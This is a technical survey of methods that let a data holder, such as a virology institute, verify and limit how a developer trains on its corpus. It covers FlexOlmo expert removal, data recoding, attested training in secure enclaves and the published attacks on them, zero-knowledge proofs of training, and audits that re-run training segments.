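FlexOlmo is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains several blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that chooses which experts process a given fragment of text. Developers normally train the experts and the router together on all the data. In FlexOlmo, each data holder trains its own expert separately:

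1. Every holder starts from the same public model, which has 7 billion weights and was trained on 1 trillion tokens of web text.
2. The holder sets up a version with two experts, both copied from the public model. It freezes one of them, along with the layers' shared parts, and trains the other on its own data.
3. The holder also trains a router vector, a list of numbers that represents what its data look like. The starting values come from averaging numerical summaries of sample documents.
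4. Whoever assembles the final model places the experts side by side and stacks their router vectors. This needs no joint training and no access to anyone's data.

Each new expert learns to work with the same frozen public expert, and therefore indirectly with the other new experts. When Shi and colleagues left out this coordinated training in a smaller test with four experts, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

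In the finished model, the router compares an input x with each expert's router vector and selects the experts with the highest scores. The layer's output is a weighted sum:

y = p₁M₁(x) + p₂M₂(x) + …

Here Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and pᵢ is the share that the router gives it. The operator can switch an expert off without retraining by removing its weights and its router vector. The sum then runs over the remaining experts.

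The full version has one public expert and seven others, with 37 billion weights in total, of which 20 billion are active at a time. The seven extra datasets cover news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. Shi and colleagues chose them to resemble closed data and acted as the data holders themselves, so no hospital or publisher trained an expert on its own systems.

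Across 31 tasks, the model's reported average relative improvement was 41% over the public model and 10.1% over earlier methods of merging separately trained models. The plain average score rose from 42.4 to 52.4, an increase of about 24%, so the 41% seems to depend on how the gains were averaged. The best earlier method scored 47.6, which agrees with the 10.1%. Most of the improvement came from subjects in which the public model was very weak. In mathematics, for example, the score rose from 8.2 to 48.5, although the mathematics expert alone reached 53.1.

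Keeping the data apart lowered performance moderately compared with training on all of it together. In the four-expert test, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while a conventional mixture-of-experts model that saw all the pooled data scored 51.5 using twice as much computing. With the same amount of computing as FlexOlmo, the conventional model scored 46.3.

Shi and colleagues also tested how much of the mathematics data could be recovered from the weights. They recovered 1.6% of 10,000 sampled documents almost word for word from a model trained on that dataset, and 0.7% from FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert included. The rate for a public model not trained on the dataset was 0.1%, because some text is predictable. They regard these figures as a likely upper bound for their datasets and recommend differentially private training for holders of sensitive data. A leak of around 1% might be acceptable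 to a news publisher, but the institute would need to know which documents could be recovered.

### When switching off an expert is a real opt-out

When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on unrelated tasks. No other expert learned from the news data, so removing the news expert also removes what the model learned from that data. However, an optional last step tunes the whole router on public documents that resemble the closed datasets, so the remaining router vectors may keep a faint trace of what those datasets were like.

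If the virology institute contributed a virus expert and the developer kept the combined model on its own servers, the developer could switch the expert on only for approved vaccine researchers. If the agreement ended, it could delete the expert without rebuilding the rest of the model. Federated averaging has no comparable way to switch off or delete one contributor's part of the model.

But the institute would rely on the developer to do these things. Switching off an expert only means not loading part of a file, and anyone who has the whole file can load that part again. A dishonest developer could keep a copy of the expert after the agreement ended, or run it for customers the institute had not approved. The same applies to removable modules that a developer builds into a single model. Shi and colleagues published a version of FlexOlmo for anyone to download. If a real data holder had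 contributed one of its experts, that holder could no longer withdraw it from people who have a copy.

The opt-out therefore depends on whoever holds the weights to honor it. The institute could host the combined model itself or choose a host that it trusts more than the developer. It would then keep control of the corpus and the expert, but it would have to run a service for the developer's customers.

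### Recoding data for one authorised model

*Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a way to release the data in an altered form that only one authorised model can use. A model's first layer responds strongly to some patterns in its input and barely to others, depending on its exact weights. The method adds strong noise made up of patterns that the authorised model's first layer barely responds to. If W is that layer's weights, x the input and δ the noise, then Wδ is close to zero, so W(x + δ) is close to Wx. The layer's output is therefore almost the same as for the original data, whereas in a model with other weights it is mostly noise.

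In a test on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, an authorised image classifier was right 80.2% of the time on recoded pictures and 80.3% on the originals. Four other classifiers scored 0.1% or less on the recoded pictures. The results were weaker when pictures were recoded for one of the five models tested. That model's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 71.7%, and an unauthorised model still classified 12.9% of the recoded pictures correctly. The protection also held when Wang and colleagues retrained other models on recoded examples. But they point out that the recoding is not encryption, so the evidence for its security is mainly that their own attacks failed.

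Recoding ties data to a particular model rather than to a purpose. If a hospital recoded patients' scans for a narrow diagnostic model, it could stop a contractor from running them through another system, which would limit their use almost entirely to that diagnosis. If the scans were recoded for a general-purpose model, the contractor could still use them for almost anything.

Recoding also works only at inference, when someone feeds new data into a finished model. Whoever recodes the data needs access to the authorised model's weights. The institute could not protect its training corpus this way, because the vaccine model's final weights do not exist until training on that corpus is finished.

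## Training inside secure enclaves

Federated learning works only if the institute owns enough hardware to train the model. With a secure enclave, the institute can instead send the encrypted corpus to someone else's computer and let one agreed program read it there. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated area where the processor shields code and data from whoever operates the machine. The processor stops other software from reading the area and, in many designs, encrypts its memory.

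Intel's earlier enclave technology, SGX, protects a single program. Newer server processors can protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. NVIDIA has extended the protection to its graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computation in AI training.

### From encrypted corpus to trained model

Suppose the developer of the vaccine model has a server with these chips. The arrangement has seven steps:

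1. The institute and the developer agree on a training program, including rules for what it may output. They record its measurement, a hash of the software that the machine will load.
2. The institute encrypts the corpus, sends the encrypted copy to the developer and keeps the key.
3. The developer starts an enclave with the agreed program, and the processor measures what it loads.
4. The institute sends a fresh random number. The hardware signs this number together with the measurement, which produces an attestation.
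5. The institute checks the attestation. Only if everything matches does it send the key, encrypted so that this enclave alone can open it.
6. The program decrypts the corpus inside the enclave and trains the model.
7. The program releases whatever the agreed rules allow, such as the finished weights.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the attestation in step 4 as:

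σ = Sign(sk, Hash(code), nonce)

Here sk is a secret key that the hardware protects, and the nonce is the institute's random number. The institute verifies the signature σ with the matching public key. Because the nonce is new each time, the developer cannot reuse an old attestation.

For TDX, Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* lists several checks a verifier can make in step 5. The signature should trace back to Intel, which shows that a genuine Intel processor produced it. The processor's security components should be at an acceptable version, and the measurement should match the agreed one. The program can also add its own data to the attestation, such as a fingerprint of its public key, and the institute can use that key to encrypt its reply. The GPU needs a separate attestation, because a genuine processor could otherwise pass the corpus to an unprotected GPU.

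In practice a key server would make these checks automatically. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a post by a company that sells such services, explains that machines in a large system start and stop all the time. Each new machine has to pass the check before it receives the same long-lived secret.

The institute enforces the purpose in step 5, when it releases or withholds the key. Before then, the developer has only an unreadable file. Once the institute releases the key, it cannot control the run and depends on the program it approved in step 1. The limits on training and output in steps 6 and 7 hold only because they are part of that program. If the developer adds a line of code that saves a readable copy of the corpus, the measurement changes and the institute withholds the key.

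This makes it easier to check the claim that the corpus was used for nothing else. If the hardware works as intended, only enclaves that received the key could read the corpus, and the institute's own log lists them all.

### PAL\*M

Key release controls who can read the corpus, but the institute also wants evidence for the approved-use claim, that the finished weights came from the agreed run. Laminator, an early system for producing such evidence, carried out the whole operation inside one SGX enclave and had the hardware sign hashes of the inputs and outputs. It worked for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, but it used only the main processor and needed all the data in enclave memory, neither of which is practical for a large language model.

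*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that combines a TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Its software hashes the inputs to an operation, runs the operation, hashes the outputs and passes the hashes to the processor. The processor adds its measurement of the virtual machine, and a separate Intel enclave signs the result. For pretraining, the hashes cover the model's design, the training settings, the tokenizer (which splits text into fragments), the dataset and the finished weights. A checker who knows the expected hashes can confirm that this dataset and these settings produced these weights, without seeing the data or the weights.

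The dataset is the hardest part to hash. Training software usually leaves a large dataset on an ordinary disk and reads the records in random order. The developer controls the disk, so it could alter a record after the software had hashed the file but before training on it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment the training program reads it. An ordinary running hash would give a different result for every reading order, so Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash, which ignores order. It turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers together, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime q. For one pass through n records:

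H = h(r₁, 1) × h(r₂, 2) × … × h(rₙ, n) mod q

Suppose q is 101 and three records have the numbers 7, 12 and 5. The product of the numbers is 420, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by q, and the order of multiplication does not affect this result. If the developer replaces the third record with one whose number is 6, the result is 100. If the program reads the first record twice, the result is 11. A false dataset with the same result would be easy to find with such a small prime, so PAL\*M uses a 2,048-bit prime.

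The second entry in each bracket is the record's position in the dataset. Without it, the developer could supply record 5 when the program requests record 9, and vice versa, without changing the product. Including the position exposes this swap, which matters because the order of training can affect the model. PAL\*M can also attest that a multiset hash and an ordinary hash belong to the same dataset, which is useful if the institute recorded only an ordinary hash when it signed the agreement.

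Chantasantitam and colleagues tested the system on one H100. The "large" models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-Mini, which have between 3.8 and 8 billion weights.

| Operation | Model and data | Overhead, data in memory | Overhead, data on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | GPT-2 (124 million weights) on BookCorpus, a collection of novels | 0.01% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning | The three large models on about 52,000 instructions with answers | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–2.3% |
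| Quantisation (storing weights less precisely to save memory) | Llama-3.1-8B, no dataset | 4.8% | – |
| Evaluation | The three large models on MMLU | 0.9–2.5% | 7.7–11.2% |
| Chat session | The three large models, 50 prompts | 3.8–11.4% | – |
| Preparing the dataset | 1% of BookCorpus | 0.4% | 38% |

According to the paper's summary, the overhead is below 11% for common operations, but the highest evaluation and chat figures are slightly above that. The percentages are shares of the total running time, including attestation, so they understate the slowdown. For example, a single question to Llama took 43 seconds with attestation and 15 without, which counts as an overhead of 66%. Attesting dataset preparation also has a high overhead, but the developer has to do it only once.

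The training overhead is modest and should shrink as a share of training time as models grow, because hashing a record takes about 2.4 milliseconds regardless of what the program then does with it, while a larger model spends longer on each record. It is less clear whether the design works at scale. The pretraining run took about seven hours on a single GPU and produced a model thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. PAL\*M could in principle combine hashes from many machines, but Chantasantitam and colleagues leave proofs of distributed training to future work.

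They assume that the Intel and NVIDIA hardware is trustworthy. They exclude from their analysis side channels (indirect leaks through signals such as timing), physical attacks and attempts to block the service. Under these assumptions, they use Tamarin, a protocol-checking tool, to verify that a dishonest developer cannot forge or replay an attestation unnoticed. The result depends on the hardware's signing keys remaining secret.

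PAL\*M is also designed to protect the integrity of the record rather than the secrecy of the data, so it does not stop a developer that can read the dataset from using it again. The institute therefore needs the attested record to support the claim that the data was used as approved, and encryption with key release to support the claim that it was used for nothing else.

### The cost on larger machines

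Chantasantitam and colleagues compared PAL\*M with the same work in a TDX virtual machine, so their figures leave out the overhead of the enclave itself. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured that overhead on a server with eight B200 GPUs by running the same jobs with the protection on and off. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential AI, which has a commercial interest in low figures, but they report the unfavourable results in detail.

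Training was 10 to 13% slower inside secure enclaves. The same work took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95 for a model with 41 billion weights, and 2.40 seconds instead of 2.16 for a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion. The GPUs calculated as fast as before, and the entire slowdown came from encrypting the traffic between them. The slowdown rose to 24% when the 41-billion-weight model used a faster, less precise number format, because communication then took up a larger share of each step.

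The same study's much lower figure of 1 to 3% applies only to inference with carefully tuned software. With standard software, the loss was 30 to 40%. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports losses of 35 to 63% of inference throughput on NVIDIA's older H200, with the smallest losses when the GPU handled many requests at once. A quoted loss of "a few percent" for confidential computing therefore probably refers to well-tuned inference.

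A frontier training run spreads over thousands of GPUs in many servers, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. They note that turning on GPU protection blocks the fast direct route between a GPU and the network, so data has to go through the main processor. The overhead would therefore probably be higher than on one server. Newer hardware can protect more than a single server. NVIDIA says its Rubin platform provides the first trusted execution environment that covers an entire rack, and VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every link between 72 GPUs and 36 main processors.

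There seems to be no public account of a frontier-scale training run inside enclaves. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* mentions that people have used enclaves to train proprietary AI models, but gives no names or sizes. The 41-billion-weight benchmark measured speed and did not produce a finished model.

The institute may not need a frontier-scale run, because its corpus is specialised and the developer could fine-tune an existing open model on it. Enclaves are already fast enough for that kind of project. In the PAL\*M tests, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on one GPU took about four and a half hours with a method that trains only a small part of the weights.

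### Code is not purpose

A measurement identifies the agreed program exactly, but the institute cannot tell from it whether the program serves vaccine research. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, states that "SEV-SNP protects the execution environment, not the program running inside it." *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes two doubts that a user may have. An enclave can settle whether the output came from running the stated program on the stated input, but not whether the program reflects what people intended.

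Someone therefore has to review the code, but a training program relies on an operating system, GPU drivers and large software libraries, and few virology institutes could review all of that. They could hire an auditor, or insist on widely used open-source components and review only the developer's additions. Either approach would make a hidden function less likely, but the attestation would still be valid if the program contained one.

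The institute's main worry is that the model could learn something dangerous, which can happen even when the code is flawless and the training is done honestly. PAL\*M can sign a test score together with a hash of the model that achieved it, which gives the institute reliable evidence of how that model performed on that test. People still have to decide which test would reveal a dangerous capability and what score is acceptable.

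### Who has physical custody

The company that runs a cloud server usually also owns the building. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that users of the technology need not trust this company as the operator of the software, but must trust it to keep the physical machine secure. A hospital that rents a server from a large cloud provider may be content with that. If the developer trains in its own data centre, however, the institute has to trust the party it wanted protection from not to tamper with the hardware.

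In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on secure enclaves, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, all of which require physical access to the machine. Intel (2025) acknowledged that the first two could compromise material protected by SGX, including the keys that sign attestations. Battering RAM also let an attacker read and change protected memory at will. These two attacks affected an older generation of Intel server processors, but Intel confirmed in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the third affected the fourth and fifth generations and the current Xeon 6. SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail could extract secret keys from both TDX and SEV-SNP enclaves. With stolen attestation keys, an attacker could also undermine NVIDIA's GPU protection and run AI workloads without an enclave.

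A developer that used such an attack could read the corpus during the approved run. It could also use a stolen signing key to produce a convincing attestation for an enclave that doesn't exist, and the institute would then send the corpus key to an ordinary computer. In both cases the institute's log would look normal.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel also considers physical attacks out of scope, but it recommends an optional memory setting on newer processors that gives some extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier grants that the attacks need physical access but objects that this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are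 supposed to secure against."

The manufacturers did publish this exclusion beforehand, as they say. But for the institute, Schneier's standard is the relevant one whenever the developer owns the machines. A better product is also unlikely to arrive soon, because a fix requires changes to the processor's memory encryption, as Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor*. Intel's older SGX for consumer computers resisted this class of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. Today's server enclaves seem to give up some physical protection in exchange for low overhead.

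Some attacks do not require opening the machine. In October 2025, researchers reported a timing attack that could recover certain data from TDX enclaves. According to Flashbots' *T-time attack analysis*, the attacker needs full control of the host computer. A developer with its own servers has that control by default. Flashbots, which builds infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain, concluded that its own products were not directly affected because it rents from cloud providers it trusts.

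In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reported a software-only attack on the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. The attack extracted the root secret behind a chip's attestation keys. AMD had tied these keys to the version of the chip's security software so that a verifier could tell an updated machine from an outdated one, but a verifier can no longer do this reliably for the affected chips.

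The institute can refuse attestations from processors with known weaknesses. But it has to decide whether to accept an attestation before the next weakness becomes public, and it cannot take back a corpus that a developer has already read.

### Putting the machines in other hands

The most common response to the physical attacks is to keep the developer away from the hardware. A cloud provider or another third party hosts the machines, and the developer can use them only over the network. The institute then needs to know that an attestation comes from one of the host's machines, because an ordinary attestation identifies the software but not who controls the processor.

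Several groups have proposed ways to prove this. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a draft by three Intel engineers (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), describes a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. Sakurai's TEE Anchor applies the same idea to Intel, AMD and Arm processors. The host signs a certificate containing each processor's unique identifier. The institute checks the attestation as usual, then compares its identifier with those in the host's certificate. A developer who steals a signing key from its own server still fails this check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that server's processor. The extra check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel machines.

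Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes this approach as combining two roots of trust, the chip manufacturer and the data centre operator. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the host's own machines through poor management or tampering before delivery. A certificate shows who is responsible for a machine, but the institute must still trust the operator's locks, guards and staff.

Third-party hosting is still a large improvement if the host is independent, because it has little use for a virology corpus and a lot of business to lose. The improvement is smaller if the developer is the host's biggest customer or part of the same company. If the developer owns the data centre, an ownership certificate only confirms that the host isn't independent. For parties that don't want to rely on one host, Sakurai describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations that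 keeps a joint register of where processors are located. Its methods include sending members to see the machines in person, and a majority must approve each new entry. This is slow and costly, but it may suit a small number of machines that handle hazardous data.

### Keeping the weights inside

Once the program releases readable weights, the enclave can no longer control their use, and nothing requires the developer to produce an attestation for later uses.

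The parties can avoid this by never exporting the weights in readable form. The training program encrypts them, and the institute gives the key only to enclaves that run an approved program for answering questions. Customers receive answers, and the developer stores a file it cannot read. When the project ends, the institute stops releasing the key. Once the last running enclave shuts down, every encrypted copy is useless, including copies the institute never knew about, which a deletion check on a list of machines would not cover. NHS England can similarly stop Foresight by closing access, but here the institute doesn't have to run the facility itself.

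The enclave would slow tuned software only slightly. The larger drawback is that the developer would need the institute's approval for each new program it used to inspect, correct or build on its own model. A company planning a commercial product might well refuse these terms, but they seem reasonable for a model with extensive knowledge of dangerous viruses.

The arrangement depends on the same hardware as training does, but for longer, since training may take days and a useful model may stay in service for years. A successful attack at any time in those years would expose the weights.

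A model's answers also have to leave the enclave, and Duddu and He found that they can disclose confidential documents. They trained their models to avoid repeating sensitive passages and added a monitor that rewrites suspicious answers, which reduced leakage to a negligible level in their tests. But such a monitor looks for particular secrets, so a customer can still collect enough harmless answers to train another model.

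## Proving by cryptography how a model was trained

An attestation is only as reliable as the chip that signed it, and the developer may own that chip. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on the chip. It proves cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and anyone can check it on an ordinary computer. The developer could train the vaccine model on any machines it liked, then prove to the institute, without revealing the model's weights, that it had followed the agreed procedure. However, proving a training step can take thousands of times as long as the step itself, whereas enclaves slow training by perhaps a tenth.

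### Commitments and proofs

The developer first has to fix what the proof is about by publishing a commitment, a short value calculated from a file and a secret random number. The commitment is binding, so the developer cannot later pretend that it stood for another file. It is also hiding, so nobody can work out the file from it. An ordinary hash is binding too, but because it lacks the secret random number, anyone who guesses the file's contents can confirm the guess by hashing it. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *zkLLMPoT* that this is a real risk for model weights. Proof systems round weights to a limited range of values, so an auditor might guess a row of them and confirm the guess.

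In a common scheme, the commitment to a number m is:

C = gᵐ × hʳ

Here g and h are public and r is the random number. To open C as two different values of m, the developer would have to work out how g and h are related. Nobody knows an efficient way to do that on ordinary computers if the parties choose g and h properly.

A good proof about the committed files has four properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest developer can always produce a proof that the institute accepts.
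- Soundness: if the statement is false, a dishonest developer has only a negligible chance of getting a proof accepted.
- Zero knowledge: the institute learns that the statement is true and nothing more.
- Succinctness: the proof is short and quick to check, even if the computation behind it was very long.

The institute already knows its own corpus, so a zero-knowledge proof mainly protects the developer's weights and any other data used in the training run. If a regulator or a customer checks the proof instead, the proof also protects the corpus.

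Succinctness may seem impossible, since checking a calculation normally means repeating it. Many proof systems achieve it with a technique called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about one random point. Suppose the developer has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. One formula produces all four numbers:

g(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy

It gives 3 at (0, 0), 5 at (0, 1), 2 at (1, 0) and 7 at (1, 1). The check then runs as follows:

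1. The developer adds up g over both values of y and sends the result, 8 + x. The institute puts in 0 and 1, gets 8 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 17.
2. The institute picks a random x, say 4, which turns 8 + x into 12. The developer now has to show that g(4, 0) and g(4, 1) add up to 12.
3. The developer sends g(4, y), which is 14y − 1. The institute puts in 0 and 1, gets −1 and 13, and confirms the total of 12.
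4. The institute picks a random y, say 10, for which 14y − 1 is 139. It asks the developer to prove from the commitment that g(4, 10) is 139.

If the true total were not 17, the developer would have to send a wrong expression in step 1 to pass the first test. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the wrong expression would almost certainly give the wrong value at the institute's random x. Real systems choose x from about 2²⁵⁵ values. Each round halves the table, so a million numbers take 20 rounds. Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying tables of numbers, which means calculating many sums. For other operations, such as exponentials, the proof shows that each result appears in a public table.

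### What a full proof of training asserts

A full proof of training asserts that certain committed weights are the result of running a stated algorithm on a committed dataset. In symbols, the developer proves that it knows a dataset D and weights W such that:

C_D commits to D, C_W commits to W, and W = Train(D, W₀, s)

W₀ stands for the starting weights and s for the settings, including the random choices that fix the order of the data. If the institute has checked that C_D stands for its corpus plus the other data the parties agreed on, this is the whole approved-use claim. Because D is the complete dataset, the proof also rules out extra data in that run. Unlike an attestation, the proof doesn't depend on who owns the machines.

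The proof does not show that the algorithm was a sensible choice or that the model is safe. The institute also has to make sure that the developer's product runs on the committed weights.

### The cost of proving every step

Early proofs of this kind dealt with very simple models. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) proved the training of a logistic regression (a type of statistical model) with about a thousand weights. The prover took close to an hour for the data-dependent preparation and just under ten minutes for the proof itself.

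*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to deep networks with a system called Kaizen. After each iteration (one adjustment of the weights), the developer commits to the new weights and produces a proof that covers the whole run so far, by folding the proof of the latest iteration into the previous proof. The proof stays between one and two megabytes and takes about a tenth of a second to check, however long the run was.

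Producing the proof is much slower. The test model was VGG-11, an image network with about 10 million weights, trained on 16 pictures per iteration. A preprint reported a proving time of 22 minutes per iteration, and Liang and colleagues cite the later published figure of 882 seconds, or about 15 minutes. A modern GPU performs the same training step in well under a second.

At 15 minutes per iteration, proving a training run of 100,000 iterations would take 25,000 hours, or nearly three years. Spreading the work over many machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. A frontier model has at least 10,000 times as many weights as VGG-11, and each of its training steps processes far more data.

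Other systems reportedly take less time, but not on comparable tasks. Liang and colleagues list one that takes 328 seconds per iteration for an image network with 3.5 million weights, which is no faster than Kaizen relative to the model's size. Some provers need less than a minute per step for a simpler 16-layer network, but 100,000 steps at that rate would still take over two months. Proving that a run was also differentially private has taken about 100 hours for a model with only 41,000 weights.

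All these methods require more computation as the number of training iterations grows. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by proving that the finished model is close to the best possible one for the data, however the developer arrived at it. This works for simple statistical models with a single best solution, but training a large neural network has no unique end point. As of October 2026, Liang and colleagues still considered it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model.

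### Proving part of the claim

Several researchers have therefore settled for narrower proofs. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) links a model to datasets that an authority has signed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proves each step of a restricted kind of fine-tuning and ties it to a data policy. Liang and colleagues prove only how the finished model performs.

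| System | What the developer proves | What the institute has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| ZKPROV (Namazi and colleagues) | The institute signed the dataset, and the developer committed to a particular change in the weights | Training on that dataset caused the change |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (Akgül and colleagues) | Every step used committed records and the agreed settings | The base model's history is acceptable, and the records carry the right labels |
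| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | The committed model achieved a certain score on passages that the auditor chose afterwards | Everything about the training data and procedure |

With ZKPROV, the institute would sign a short description of its corpus that includes a hash of the contents. The developer fine-tunes a base model and subtracts the old weights from the new ones to get the difference in each layer, ΔW. It then multiplies ΔW entry by entry with a list of pseudo-random numbers, v, and adds up the results to get a fingerprint for the layer, B = ⟨ΔW, v⟩. The list v is derived from the developer's commitments to the signed description and the signature. The proof establishes that the signature is valid, that ΔW is the difference between the two sets of weights, and that the fingerprints are correct. The proof took 0.8 seconds on a laptop for 8 layers and 1.5 seconds for 32, although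 a comparison elsewhere in the paper gives 122 seconds.

Namazi and colleagues conclude that the model could not have reached its final state without exposure to the dataset. This seems to claim too much, because none of the relations they prove involves a training step, and the same relations would hold for weights trained on different data. The part of the proof about a model's answer has a similar gap, because it checks a hash of the question and answer but not the calculation that produced the answer. The system is fast largely because it leaves out the part that takes a lot of computation to prove. Namazi and colleagues suggest combining it with Kaizen, which would supply the missing proof of training but also bring back that computation.

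Verifiable Fine-Tuning covers the training steps. It saves time by using LoRA, which freezes a layer's original weights W and adds the product of two much smaller tables, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W has about 16.8 million entries. If each small table has 8 numbers along its shorter side, the two have about 66,000 entries in total, or 0.4% as many, and the developer only has to prove updates to those.

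Before training, the developer commits to the dataset as a tree of hashes, in which each record's hash also covers its source, licence and policy labels. It also publishes the hash of a manifest that lists the permitted sources, the training settings and any quotas. For each step, it then proves that the records came from the committed dataset and that it calculated the update according to the manifest. It can do so without revealing which records it used. The quotas take the form of a sum over all the steps in one pass through the data:

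Σ M eₜ ≤ γ

Here eₜ marks the records used in step t, M assigns each record to a category, and γ is the limit for each category. One limit in the experiments allowed at most 600 medical records per pass. The institute could set the limit for its most sensitive records to zero. But the proof can only confirm that a record has a permitted label, not that the label is correct, so someone the institute trusts would have to label the records.

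With tables 8 numbers wide, each training step took 16.8 seconds to prove on a server with two to four GPUs. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours to prove. Combining the step proofs took another nine minutes. The final proof was 4.1 megabytes and took less than a fifth of a second to check. The simplified arithmetic in the proof made the model slightly worse, raising its perplexity by 2 to 3%.

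If these figures hold up, the method is affordable for the sort of project the institute is considering. They call for some caution, though, because the description of the experiments does not name the base model. Liang and colleagues needed 41 to 59 seconds to prove a single forward pass (the calculation that turns text into predictions) over 512 tokens in models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. Akgül and colleagues report a shorter time to prove a forward pass, a backward pass (which works out how to adjust the weights) and an update, over 64 passages of up to 2,048 tokens. Better hardware is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The base model was probably small, or the step proofs cover less of the calculation than the description suggests.

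zkLLMPoT leaves out training altogether. The auditor and the developer first agree on a measure, such as how well the model predicts a passage, and the developer commits to its weights. Only then does the auditor choose the passages. The developer runs the model on them and proves the score. This order stops it from tuning the model to the test or substituting a better model for it. The cost does not depend on how long the training took.

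According to Liang and colleagues, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model of 13 billion. Checking takes less than half a second. The developer must also commit to the weights once per model, which takes two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models. These times are estimates for a complete proof, because they add up separate measurements of a language model's main operations on artificial data. Each proof covers one passage of 512 tokens, or roughly a page of text. A test with 1,000 such passages could take around 14 hours for one of the smaller models, unless the developer can save time by proving many at once.

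This would be a good way for the institute to check the agreed capabilities. It could require a minimum score on questions about vaccines and a maximum score on questions about a subject that the agreement excludes, and the developer could not prepare for either. But the result would not show what data the model was trained on. A model might do well on virology because the developer trained it on the corpus or on public papers about the same subject. Liang and colleagues warn against reading such a certificate as "a broader guarantee about a model's safety, provenance, or fitness".

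### Re-running parts of the training

An older approach is for an auditor to repeat part of the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer give the auditor a transcript of the training run. The transcript contains the data, code, settings and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The auditor picks a segment between two checkpoints, trains from the first on the stated data, and compares the result with the second.

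The two results never match exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences. The auditor therefore calculates a relative error:

error = distance(Ŵ, W) / average of distance(Ŵ, V) and distance(W, V)

V is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W is the reported checkpoint at the end, and Ŵ is the auditor's own result. If both runs moved the weights by a distance of 10 and ended up 0.5 apart, the error is 5%. The auditor decides in advance how large an error it will accept.

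Re-running every segment would take as much computation as the original training, so Choi and colleagues add a test that needs less. A model predicts a record unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage then fades. If the developer really used the stated data in a segment, the advantage should appear at the next checkpoint. The auditor can test this on 1% of the data in every segment, and the new tests together add about 1.3% to the computation needed for the training run. The developer also has to derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. If the developer changed a single character of the dataset afterwards, the order would be completely different and would no longer fit the checkpoints. This makes it very hard to invent a false dataset that leads to the final weights.

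Choi and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, and on published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion weights. It detected transcripts that joined two different runs or contained invented checkpoints, and runs that had skipped part of the stated data. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for applying the method to modern models.

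Secretly added data is harder to catch. The memorisation test cannot find it, because the auditor doesn't know which records to test. Re-running a segment exposes it only if the auditor picks a segment that contains it. If the developer added data to a tenth of all segments, an auditor who re-runs 20 at random has an 88% chance of picking at least one of them. The chance falls to 2% if the developer added data to one segment in a thousand. A large addition to one segment leaves a visible jump in the weights, but Choi and colleagues accept that their method would miss a modest amount of data in a few segments.

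This weakness matters a great deal to the institute because its corpus is small compared with the trillions of tokens in a pretraining run. If the developer secretly added the corpus to another model's training data, the transcript of that run might well pass inspection. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists further limits. The method does not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the data does not exist before training begins. Choi and colleagues also tested only one form of cheating at a time, although a dishonest developer could combine several.

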